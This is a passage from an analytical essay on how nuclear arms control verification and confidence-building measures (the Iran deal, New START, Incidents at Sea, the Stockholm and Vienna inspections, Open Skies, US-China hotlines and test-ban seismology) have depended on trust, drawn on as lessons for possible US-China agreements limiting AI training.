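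Iran then used the inspections as leverage. In December 2020 its parliament passed a law that required the government to cut back monitoring unless sanctions relief came. The following February Iran wrote to the agency that it would stop applying the additional protocol and the deal's other "voluntary transparency measures" (letter reproduced in IAEA, 2021). It went on to enrich uranium to 60 per cent purity, against the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent (The Washington Times, 2026). Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

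Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on the 13th, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material. France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions in August 2025, and the sanctions returned. A second war broke out in February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, by November, the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and nobody outside Iran could account for the country's highly enriched uranium.

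The Iranian case partly undermines and partly supports the claim that trust must come first. Hostile governments agreed on very intrusive inspection, and it worked. Inspectors first confirmed that Iran was keeping the limits, then showed fairly promptly that it had begun to exceed them. But they could only establish whether Iran was complying. Trump objected to the terms of the deal, so evidence of compliance did not resolve his objection. Iran also had no way to verify that the next American president would want what Obama had wanted.

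The Iran case is also a limited guide to the United States and China. In that agreement, the IAEA inspected only Iran, which accepted inspectors while under heavy sanctions and got relief in return. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to have such leverage over the other, and each would want to inspect the other as well as being open to inspection itself.

### New START

New START was an agreement between equals, the United States and Russia. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010, when both governments were trying to repair relations. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

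The two countries exchanged full lists of their forces twice a year and notified each other whenever something on the lists changed, for example when a missile moved from a base to a repair plant. Each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons, to compare the lists with what was there. By early 2023 the State Department had counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications.

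Ten visits a year are not many for a force of several hundred missiles, but a cheating state could not know where the inspectors would go. Suppose Russia had secretly loaded extra warheads onto a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors counted the warheads on one randomly chosen missile per visit. They would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year, and an 88 per cent chance within two. The real odds were somewhat lower because some visits went to bomber bases, but a violation large enough to matter would still have carried a considerable risk of being caught.

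The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, supposedly for a short time, but the inspections never resumed. In February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years, although relations were already poor. After invading Ukraine, Russia refused in August 2022 to let inspections restart, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. Lewis and Stein (2022) asked in *New New START or New Finish?*, a podcast episode from that November, how anyone could carry out on-site inspections during a conventional war. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He accused the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of helping Ukraine attack the bases of Russian nuclear bombers, and said it was absurd for the same countries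 to expect to inspect those bases. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data and most notifications.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did too. Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Those six months ended in August.

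Nothing has replaced the treaty. In June the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said a full strategic dialogue would require, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, whether between two countries or three, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

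Verification ended mostly for political reasons, not because it had failed. When inspections stopped, neither side had shown that the other was over the limits. In early 2023 the State Department thought Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, but without inspections it could not vouch for the whole year. Suspicion has grown since then. David Trachtenberg, an American critic of the treaty, writes that Russia may already have put more warheads on its existing missiles. According to Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, Russia's envoy in Geneva complains that the United States is ready to do the same. Visits to missile bases could have helped to settle both concerns.

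The verification system was flawed as well as the politics. On-site inspection works only while the host agrees to it, so any quarrel between the two governments can disrupt it. Nixon and Brezhnev kept their talks going despite Vietnam, but Putin explicitly linked New START to Ukraine. Hummel and Baklitskiy (2018) had already argued in *Nuclear Arms Control and US-Russia Relations* that leaders were finding it harder to protect arms control from domestic politics and from the rest of the relationship, as the public became less afraid of nuclear war and the balance of power shifted.

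Satellites, by contrast, need no visa. The two countries lost New START's inspections and data exchanges, but they can still photograph each other's silos.

### Agreements in tense times and calm ones

Four cases are too few to show how often distrust prevents an agreement. Egel and Vaynman look at a wider range of treaties and conclude that states have signed them both when relations were good and when they were bad. Their main example from a tense period is the INF Treaty. They also cite SALT I, the US-Russian Moscow Treaty of 2002 and some confidence-building agreements between India and Pakistan, all from calmer periods. They add that cheating on old agreements does not necessarily prevent new ones.

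Their evidence consists of examples, not a count of every occasion when states might have signed an agreement, and some of the examples are hard to classify. They describe the INF Treaty as a product of tense relations, while Podvig and Woolf treat it as the result of a thaw. Both descriptions are defensible because the talks began in 1981, collapsed in 1983, and succeeded only after Gorbachev came to power. Many negotiations last long enough to include both a crisis and a recovery, so scholars can often find whichever one supports their theory.

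Egel and Vaynman also think people misuse the word "trust". In their view, a state needs to judge that the other side sees benefits in cooperating, but it does not need to believe that the other side will comply. These beliefs differ because a rival that would cheat if it could may still want a deal. But the first is still a judgement about what the rival wants, so Egel and Vaynman have shown that arms control can work without much of what people call trust, though not without all of it.

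### Trachtenberg's case against arms control

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, denies that even this minimum exists today. He argues that the United States wants stability, by which it means preserving the present international order, while Russia and China are building up their forces to replace that order. In his view, they will therefore never accept limits that seriously restrict those forces. They will sign only agreements that suit them, and will cheat while Washington complies and delays its own weapons programmes. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when needed least. Britain and the United States, for example, could easily agree to limit their weapons against each other, but have no reason to.

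If Trachtenberg is right, better inspection would make no difference, because Russia and China would rather race than accept mutual restraint.

Trachtenberg's main historical evidence is the ABM Treaty. American officials hoped that if neither side could defend itself against missiles, the Soviet Union would see less need for a large offensive force. Instead, he writes, the greatest Soviet build-up of large missiles able to attack American forces came after the treaty. This suggests that the officials had misread Soviet aims. But the ABM Treaty did not limit offensive missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited only their launchers. The Soviet Union did violate the ABM Treaty by building a radar, but it did not build the nationwide missile defence that the treaty banned. The episode is a better argument for including the important weapons in a treaty than for having no treaty.

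Rival states can agree on arms control without sharing aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control* finds that governments have sought disarmament, stability or a military advantage over their rivals, often several at once, and that successful agreements have tended to serve more than one purpose. Two rivals can both sign because each expects to gain an advantage, perhaps over different periods. Putin's offer to keep New START's limits may have been an example. If Russia feared that the United States could add warheads faster, a cap would have suited it for selfish reasons, and both countries might still have been safer. But the study also includes a warning from the naval treaties between the world wars, in which the United States and Britain held Japan to six-tenths of their strength and Japan later cheated.

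Trachtenberg's case is stronger on China, which has consistently refused to join three-way talks on nuclear reductions, but this refusal too has a simpler explanation. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has somewhat more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. A country that far behind has little reason to accept limits, whatever its plans for the world order. China's refusal is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in AI, where the gap is much narrower.

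### The agreements that nobody signed

Both sides of this debate draw mainly on agreements that were signed, which are not a representative sample. Governments tend to sign only agreements they think they can verify, or ones they would hardly mind the other side breaking. The 1963 test ban, for instance, left out underground explosions after the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on inspections.

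Studying only signed treaties can hide the effect of distrust. Suppose 100 agreements would benefit two rivals. Satellites could verify 20 of them, and the other 80 would need inspectors. If the rivals trusted each other moderately well, they would sign 50. Because they don't, they sign 10 of the 20 and none of the 80. A historian who later studied those 10 treaties would find that the parties distrusted each other every time and that compliance was good, and might conclude that trust makes no difference. The historian's records would not include the 40 agreements that distrust prevented.

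The same bias makes verification look more reliable than it is, because treaties rarely cover the things that are hardest to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention is a valuable case because governments signed it without being able to check compliance, and the result was very bad.

### Signing, inspecting and surviving a dispute

Even allowing for this bias, the claim that governments need trust to sign is the weakest of the three. Governments have signed agreements with little trust when they could monitor compliance from outside, when they could inspect, or when they thought a violation would do them little harm. A limit on AI training would be hard to monitor from outside, and a government that feared losing an AI race would care a great deal about a violation, so signing such a limit with little trust would depend on inspection.

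The Iran deal clearly shows that inspection does not always need trust. But the INF Treaty and New START, which let inspectors from Washington and Moscow onto each other's bases, both came when relations were improving. Better relations may not have been strictly necessary, since both governments also wanted something from those treaties, but none of the cases here shows two great powers opening their military sites to each other at a time of deep hostility.

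The claim about disputes has the most support, although the problem was not quite a loss of trust in the other side's compliance. Trump left the Iran deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping it, and Putin suspended New START over Ukraine. The ABM Treaty survived the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk because both governments still wanted the treaty. An agreement seems to survive a crisis only if leaders on both sides still prefer it to the alternative, which inspectors cannot ensure.

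The information inspectors gather loses its value at different speeds once they have to leave, depending on what they were monitoring. Missile forces change slowly, so American analysts could still make reasonable estimates of Russian warhead numbers almost three years after the last inspection. In Iran, inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium within days of the first bombs. AI is probably closer to the Iranian case, because a developer could train a new model in the months that two governments might spend arguing about whether to let inspectors back in.

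## How confidence-building measures work

Governments that cannot agree to limit their forces can often still agree to announce what those forces are doing and to answer questions about them. Such confidence-building measures require much less trust than limits on weapons, because states give up no tanks or missiles. The most successful ones in Cold War Europe began as voluntary measures and ended in compulsory inspection, although Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats confidence-building measures as voluntary and non-binding.

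### Why a routine is informative

An army that moves 50,000 troops towards a border may be preparing an attack or holding its usual autumn exercise, and the two can look the same in satellite pictures for weeks. A confidence-building measure helps by establishing what counts as normal. If both sides always announce large exercises six weeks ahead, an unannounced one is a warning.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a large troop movement across the border is the start of an attack. Its rival announces 99 per cent of its harmless exercises in advance, but would announce only 20 per cent of its preparations for an attack, because an announcement would cost it surprise. If the rival has said nothing, the chance of an attack becomes

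(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.45

and if the rival has announced the movement, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent.

A 45 per cent chance of attack is alarming, but the movement is still slightly more likely to be harmless. A clerk may have forgotten to send the notice. Most measures therefore also give governments a way to ask before they react. An innocent state can usually explain itself quickly, while a state preparing an attack has to lie, stall or refuse.

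The same calculation shows how a measure can fail. If attackers announced their movements as reliably as everyone else, an announcement would leave the chance of attack at 1 per cent. An announcement is informative only if making it disadvantages an attacker more than a peaceful state, which is Kydd's condition for costly signals.

Communication measures, such as hotlines, set up and maintain a channel between governments. Notification means announcing exercises or missile launches in advance, and observation means letting foreigners watch them. Rules of conduct govern how ships, aircraft and troops behave when they meet the other side's. Most agreements combine several of these measures.

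### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. By the time the Americans had drafted a reply, a second, tougher message had arrived. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, which opened that August.

The hotline was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not a telephone. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. Each leader wrote in his own language. Written messages gave both sides time to think and avoided the risks of live interpretation. Operators tested the line around the clock to find any faults before a crisis.

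The hotline's first serious use came in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria in the Six-Day War. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake. American carriers in the Mediterranean launched aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet crews nearby could have taken them for the start of an American intervention. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin where the aircraft were going and why. Kosygin could check this without trusting Johnson, because his own navy could watch what the aircraft did.

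Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. A hotline can carry threats as well as reassurance, but having one is probably still better than not, because a threat that arrives late or garbled is more dangerous than a clear one.

### Incidents at Sea

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s shadowing and harassing each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The two sides needed only two sessions of nine days each to reach an agreement,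 and the second session opened nine days after Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to the naval staffs, who treated the talks as a practical matter and kept them away from political attention.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 consists mainly of rules of conduct. The rules listed in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova 2016) include that ships must stay well clear of each other and must not hinder the other side's formations or exercise in busy shipping lanes. Captains may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement also provides for three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. Each navy reports incidents through the naval attachés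 posted to its embassy in the other capital, and the two navies meet once a year to review the incidents.

The negotiators did not agree on a minimum distance between ships, and the U.S. Naval Institute noted 45 years later that the question was still open. A specific distance would have made violations easier to prove than the phrase "well clear", which leaves more to captains' judgement and therefore to discussion at the annual meetings.

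Those meetings faced their hardest test in 1980. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) describes how the US Navy sent the *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea that April, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days, and two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against postponement because the Soviet Union might claim that the Americans had breached the agreement, and because the review was the place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. This annoyed their hosts, who repeatedly pointed out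 that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The reviews continued through the next three years, which were among the most hostile of the late Cold War. In 1983 the US Secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, said the agreement had "worked very well." He explained that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped. The Americans had also changed how their own fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman was a hawk who wanted a much larger fleet, so his praise carries some weight, though he was relying on his impressions rather than a count of incidents.

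The agreement covered only the high seas, so it did not apply in February 1988 when Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed as its own. The two governments had to negotiate a separate understanding about passage through such waters. The basic idea still spread, and twelve NATO countries eventually signed agreements of this kind with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Another US-Soviet agreement set rules for all of the two countries' armed forces (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990). The annual meetings sometimes lapsed for several years, but the U.S. Navy (2018) reported one in Moscow in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea.

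The Incidents at Sea agreement seems to have needed very little political trust. Each navy wanted its ships to return undamaged, each could see for itself whether the other was following the rules, and either could resume harassment within a day if the other did.

### From Helsinki to Stockholm

European governments started from a weaker position, because army exercises happen deep inside a country, where foreigners cannot watch them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 asked for notice of large exercises but only encouraged governments to invite observers. It covered Soviet territory only to a depth of 250 kilometres.

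Zapad-81 showed the limits of confidence-building measures. In September 1981, as the trade union Solidarity challenged Poland's communist government, the Soviet Union assembled about 100,000 troops for manoeuvres near Poland and gave notice without saying how many would take part. The United States treated this as a violation, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Soviet noncompliance* lists exercise notification alongside chemical weapons and nuclear testing. Still, the United States could object to the omission because the Helsinki rule called for the number.

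Such complaints shaped the next round of talks. In 1983 the 35 Helsinki states agreed to negotiate new measures that would be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and would apply as far east as the Urals. The talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), negotiators spent most of the first eighteen months arguing about the purpose of the talks, with the Soviet Union favouring declarations and NATO wanting concrete steps. The table compares the measures agreed in Stockholm with those in the Helsinki agreement and in the Vienna Document, the successor that the same group of states first adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011.

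| | Helsinki (1975) | Stockholm (1986) | Vienna Document (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | Over 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | At the host's choice | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Compulsory from 13,000 troops |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal | The same, plus visits to check declared forces |

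The Stockholm Document also made it hard to hold a very large exercise at short notice. Governments could not hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops unless they had announced them in the calendar issued the year before, or exercises with more than 75,000 unless they had done so two years ahead.

The inspections were the main novelty. A government that doubted another's compliance could ask to inspect a specific area, giving its reasons. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36, and could not delay the visit by disputing the reasons. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area, on the ground or from the air, with an escort and their own cameras. They could not enter military installations or other "sensitive points". No country had to accept more than one inspection a year from the same state. Members of an alliance could not inspect each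 other, which kept them from using up an ally's quota with harmless visits.

When the Stockholm talks opened, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, dismissed inspection as "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence". The Soviet ambassador accepted limited on-site inspections in August 1986 (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*). Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, attributes the change to Gorbachev and the people around him, who overcame resistance from the KGB and the military. So the concession followed a change of leadership in Moscow and owed little to any trust built by the Helsinki measures.

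### The inspection near Minsk

In August 1987 four US Army officers, led by Colonel Don Stovall, carried out the first such inspection on Soviet soil. *Conventional Forces in Europe* (Page, 1990) summarises Stovall's account. The officers inspected parts of a tank division and a motorised rifle division near Minsk, with a total of 16,500 troops and 425 tanks. The exercise was large enough to require notice but 500 troops short of the size at which observers had to be invited, so Western officers had no right to see it without an inspection. In March 1988 Soviet inspectors similarly demanded access to a NATO exercise of 14,000 troops in Norway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

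Stovall concluded from this and later inspections that the Soviet military had decided such visits posed no serious danger to it and wanted them to succeed. He saw no evidence that anyone had cheated or that any exercise had threatened a neighbour. Soviet inspectors were aggressive at first but became easier to work with. However, he thought 36 hours gave a host too much time to hide a violation. He also worried that the definition of a sensitive point was vague, though he doubted a rigid one would be better. A smaller lesson was to record vehicle numbers by camera or dictaphone to avoid counting the same tank twice.

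Compliance improved sharply. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that the Warsaw Pact invited Western observers to nine exercises in 1987, more than in the previous ten years combined. By late April 1988, the Soviet Union had inspected three NATO exercises and East Germany one, while the United States had inspected three Warsaw Pact exercises and Britain two, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1988).

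About nine inspections across a continent could not have ruled out a surprise attack. Lundin thinks they mattered for the principle of inspection, which military establishments in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had resisted. Once the Soviet Union had accepted in one agreement that it could not refuse inspectors, it could less easily argue in the next that inspection was simply a cover for spying. The INF Treaty followed in December 1987, and in its first 60 days inspectors visited 133 Soviet sites and 31 American ones, according to Page. The Vienna Document, which succeeded the Stockholm agreement, also helped with later inspections. American teams preparing to inspect under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe were briefed on findings from Vienna Document inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

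Voluntary notice became compulsory inspection over eleven years. Helsinki established that other governments had a legitimate interest in a large exercise, disputes over incomplete notices gave NATO an argument for checking them, and Gorbachev removed the Soviet veto. It is hard to say how much the first two steps would have achieved without him.

### The Vienna Document before the invasion of Ukraine

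The Stockholm negotiators exempted exercises from advance notice if the troops themselves got no warning, since armies need to practise for emergencies. A government has to announce such an exercise only when it begins, and has to invite observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours. The Vienna Document kept this exception. On 26 February 2014 Russia ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops, and the next day unmarked Russian soldiers seized Crimea's parliament building.

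Russia also kept its declared numbers just under the thresholds. For Zapad 2017, a joint exercise with Belarus, it declared 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that requires observers. Western governments thought the real total was far higher. A country can keep its declared figure low by describing one large exercise as several small ones.

The Vienna Document lets any member ask another to explain unusual military activity and requires an answer within 48 hours. Ukraine asked Russia for an explanation on 11 February 2022, when well over 100,000 Russian troops were near Ukraine's borders, and Russia did not answer in time. Russia and Belarus had meanwhile described the arrival of Russian troops in Belarus, about 30,000 by NATO's estimate, as an exercise too small to require notice, and said it would end on 20 February. On that day Belarus announced that the troops would stay, and four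 days later some of them crossed into Ukraine.

The procedure worked in one respect. Russia's silence was a bad sign, because an innocent state would have had every reason to answer. But Russia had also brushed off a Ukrainian request in April 2021, during an earlier build-up, and had then announced a withdrawal without attacking. If a state often ignores such requests in peacetime, its silence is less alarming later. By the earlier calculation, if Russia left just 40 per cent of its harmless movements unexplained, and 80 per cent of its preparations for an attack, its silence would raise a 1 per cent chance of attack only to 2 per cent.

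American and British intelligence provided a much clearer warning, but several European governments doubted it until Russia invaded Ukraine. The Vienna Document could not have stopped Russia in any case. SIPRI (1988) had called the Stockholm rules essentially "fair weather" measures, which armed forces could tolerate if they were not planning aggression.

### Open Skies

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, but the Soviet government refused. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in March 1992 and in force from 2002, gave each member a quota of unarmed flights over any part of the others' territory at 72 hours' notice. Officers from the host country flew along and could inspect the cameras, which had a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell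 a tank from a lorry. Any member could buy copies of the pictures.

By 2020 the members of the Open Skies Treaty had flown more than 1,500 missions. The United States learned fairly little new from the flights because its satellites took sharper pictures. Countries without satellites gained more. Every member also got pictures it could show in public, which the other side could not easily call forgeries because its own officers had been on the aircraft.

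The disputes over the Open Skies Treaty began when Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, and barred them from a strip along the borders of two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States called both restrictions violations and left the treaty in November 2020. Most of its European allies agreed that Russia had violated the treaty but wanted to stay in it. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not pass pictures of Russia to the United States. It was not satisfied with their assurances and left too, in December 2021.

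After the United States and Russia left the Open Skies Treaty, the Russian build-up near Ukraine was still visible because commercial satellite companies were already publishing pictures of it. But the withdrawals ended a practice in which Russian and Western officers regularly flew together and worked from the same facts. The United States left because it would not accept partial compliance, and Russia left because it would not accept being observed by a country it could no longer fly over, rather than because of any fault in the cameras.

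### US-China calls that nobody answered

China and the United States signed an agreement in January 1998 to consult each other on military safety at sea. It provided for meetings but set no rules of conduct like those of 1972. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island. For hours American officials could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

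Adding more channels did not ensure that they stayed open when relations were tense. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008, but the Chinese defence minister declined his American counterpart's request for a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023. China had also suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, including the meetings under the 1998 agreement, because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. It agreed to resume them after the two presidents met in November 2023.

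One explanation is that Chinese officers lack the authority to speak before the Communist Party's leaders have agreed on a position, which takes time in a crisis. The other is that Beijing has reasons not to want the hotline to work too well. Chinese officials have compared such arrangements to a seat belt that tempts a driver to speed. If the United States knows it can talk its way out of an accident, it will send more aircraft close to China's coast. On this view, the risk of a collision is useful to China because it falls mainly on the United States.

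This also helps explain why Incidents at Sea worked better than its Chinese equivalents. The Soviet fleet sailed all over the world, and both navies wanted to be safe near each other's ships. China and the United States mostly meet close to China, which would prefer the Americans to leave. They agreed on rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015. The Pentagon nevertheless counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole decade before. That is one side's complaint, but it suggests that written rules achieve little unless both sides want to avoid the same accident. The AI incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 will depend on the same condition.

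### Whether the measures create trust

The timing of past changes in relations fits better with the view that political trust, or at least a wish for better relations, comes before confidence-building measures than with the view that the measures produce much trust by themselves. Relations mostly got worse in the ten years after Helsinki, and the Stockholm talks stalled until Gorbachev came to power. Three decades of notices and visits under the Vienna Document did not prevent the collapse of trust between Russia and the West. This evidence is not conclusive, because nobody knows how much worse relations would have been without the measures.

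SIPRI judged in 1988 that the Stockholm measures mattered mainly because they "reflect and reinforce" cooperation that already existed. There is some evidence that they reinforced it. Soviet inspectors mellowed with practice, and the Soviet military learned that it could admit foreign officers without disaster. But they came to trust the procedure, which is different from trusting American intentions. The inspection near Minsk also took place only about three months before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, too late to have done much to persuade Moscow to accept inspectors under it. It probably did more to help the two sides carry out the treaty.

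Confidence-building measures can be worth having even if they create no trust. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* and the navy talks of the early 1980s reduced the danger of an accident between governments that continued to think badly of each other.

A more serious criticism is that the measures reward a state for looking cooperative. A government that invites observers earns goodwill abroad while giving up little, and its rivals may then become less wary or put off asking for more demanding measures. During Zapad 2017, Interfax's *Representatives from 7 states inspect Zapad 2017 exercise area* (2017) reported that teams from countries including Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic states had inspected the exercise area under the Vienna Document. Belarus had also invited foreign monitors voluntarily. Its defence ministry, quoted in Interfax's *Belarusian military observe Rapid Trident exercise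 in Ukraine* (2017), said it did so in the interests of transparency and "good-neighborliness". Less than five years later, Belarus let Russia invade Ukraine from its territory.

Belarus may well have meant the invitation sincerely in 2017, but even a sincere gesture is weak evidence of what a government will want a few years later. The criticism applies most strongly where the host decides what visitors see, since any government can find an exercise that looks harmless. It applies less to an inspection like the one near Minsk, where the Americans chose the exercise and the Soviet Union had a day and a half to get ready. A state with something to hide runs a real risk by accepting such an inspection, so accepting one is better evidence than issuing an invitation, but governments that distrust each other are much less likely to agree to these inspections.

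## Testing monitoring equipment together before a treaty

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They then argued for more than a decade about whether anyone could measure an explosion from the other side of the world precisely enough to check compliance. A joint experiment helped end the argument. Each country set off a bomb while scientists from both took readings. Researchers now cite the experiment as a precedent for verifying AI agreements, because the two governments came to accept a measuring instrument while they still distrusted each other about much else.

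### How rock made Soviet tests look bigger

The 1974 agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, relied on seismology. A large underground explosion sends out waves that stations thousands of kilometres away can record. Analysts measure the height of the first waves, turn it into a magnitude, and work back to the yield, or explosive energy, with a formula based on past explosions of known size:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + a correction for the local rock

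The American values for A and B came from explosions in Nevada and the Sahara. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The mantle beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs far less, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there. American scientists had known about the problem since the mid-1960s. When they exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

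In 1976 the US Air Force office that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well over the limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the office's scientific reviewers conceded a year later that it needed to correct its estimates for the rock. But they recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to be sure of not missing a violation.

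Making only half the correction leaves a large error, because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. If the rock made Soviet explosions look 2.5 times their real size, half the correction would still leave them looking about 1.6 times their real size (the square root of 2.5), and any test above about 95 kilotons would look like a violation.

The Reagan administration repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal Science, claimed only that distant seismometers were too inaccurate to check the 150-kiloton limit. The usual estimate of their uncertainty was a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore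 have been 300. That was possible, but only about one 300-kiloton test in 40 would give a reading of 150 or less, so a government planning a series of such tests could not count on every reading being that low.

The error from the rock was more serious because it shifted every reading in the same direction. The remedy was calibration, which means taking seismometer readings of an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site. The treaty already required each country to hand over data on two past tests for each type of geology, but only after ratification. Some US senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure the yields. The data might have reassured them, but the two countries did not exchange it until June 1988.

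Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that wanted a complete test ban, so he was not neutral in this dispute. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found in 1988 that the Soviet readings were consistent with the Soviet Union keeping to the limit.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Meanwhile, the NRDC had agreed directly with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in late May 1986 to put seismic stations near both countries' test sites. American university scientists set up the first one in Kazakhstan on 9 July. One station was less than 100 miles from the Soviet test site, as the Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* noted.

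The Soviet leadership formally backed the project on the day the first station opened. In *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986), the Communist Party's Central Committee also told the party's propaganda department to promote the project and ordered a television report with interviews of the American scientists. Moscow clearly wanted the publicity, and it had to let the Americans in to get it.

*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the three Kazakh stations. The team began with portable instruments and then prepared boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep in granite hills, where there is less surface noise. Soviet staff were to run the stations around the clock, with visiting Americans based at the network's headquarters. Because of Gorbachev's testing moratorium, there were no Soviet nuclear explosions to record for seven months. The scientists could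 still study how well the Kazakh rock carried seismic waves, which was the subject of the dispute over the correction.

Stations inside a country can also record types of wave that are often too weak to measure far away. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that combining three independent estimates, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.5.

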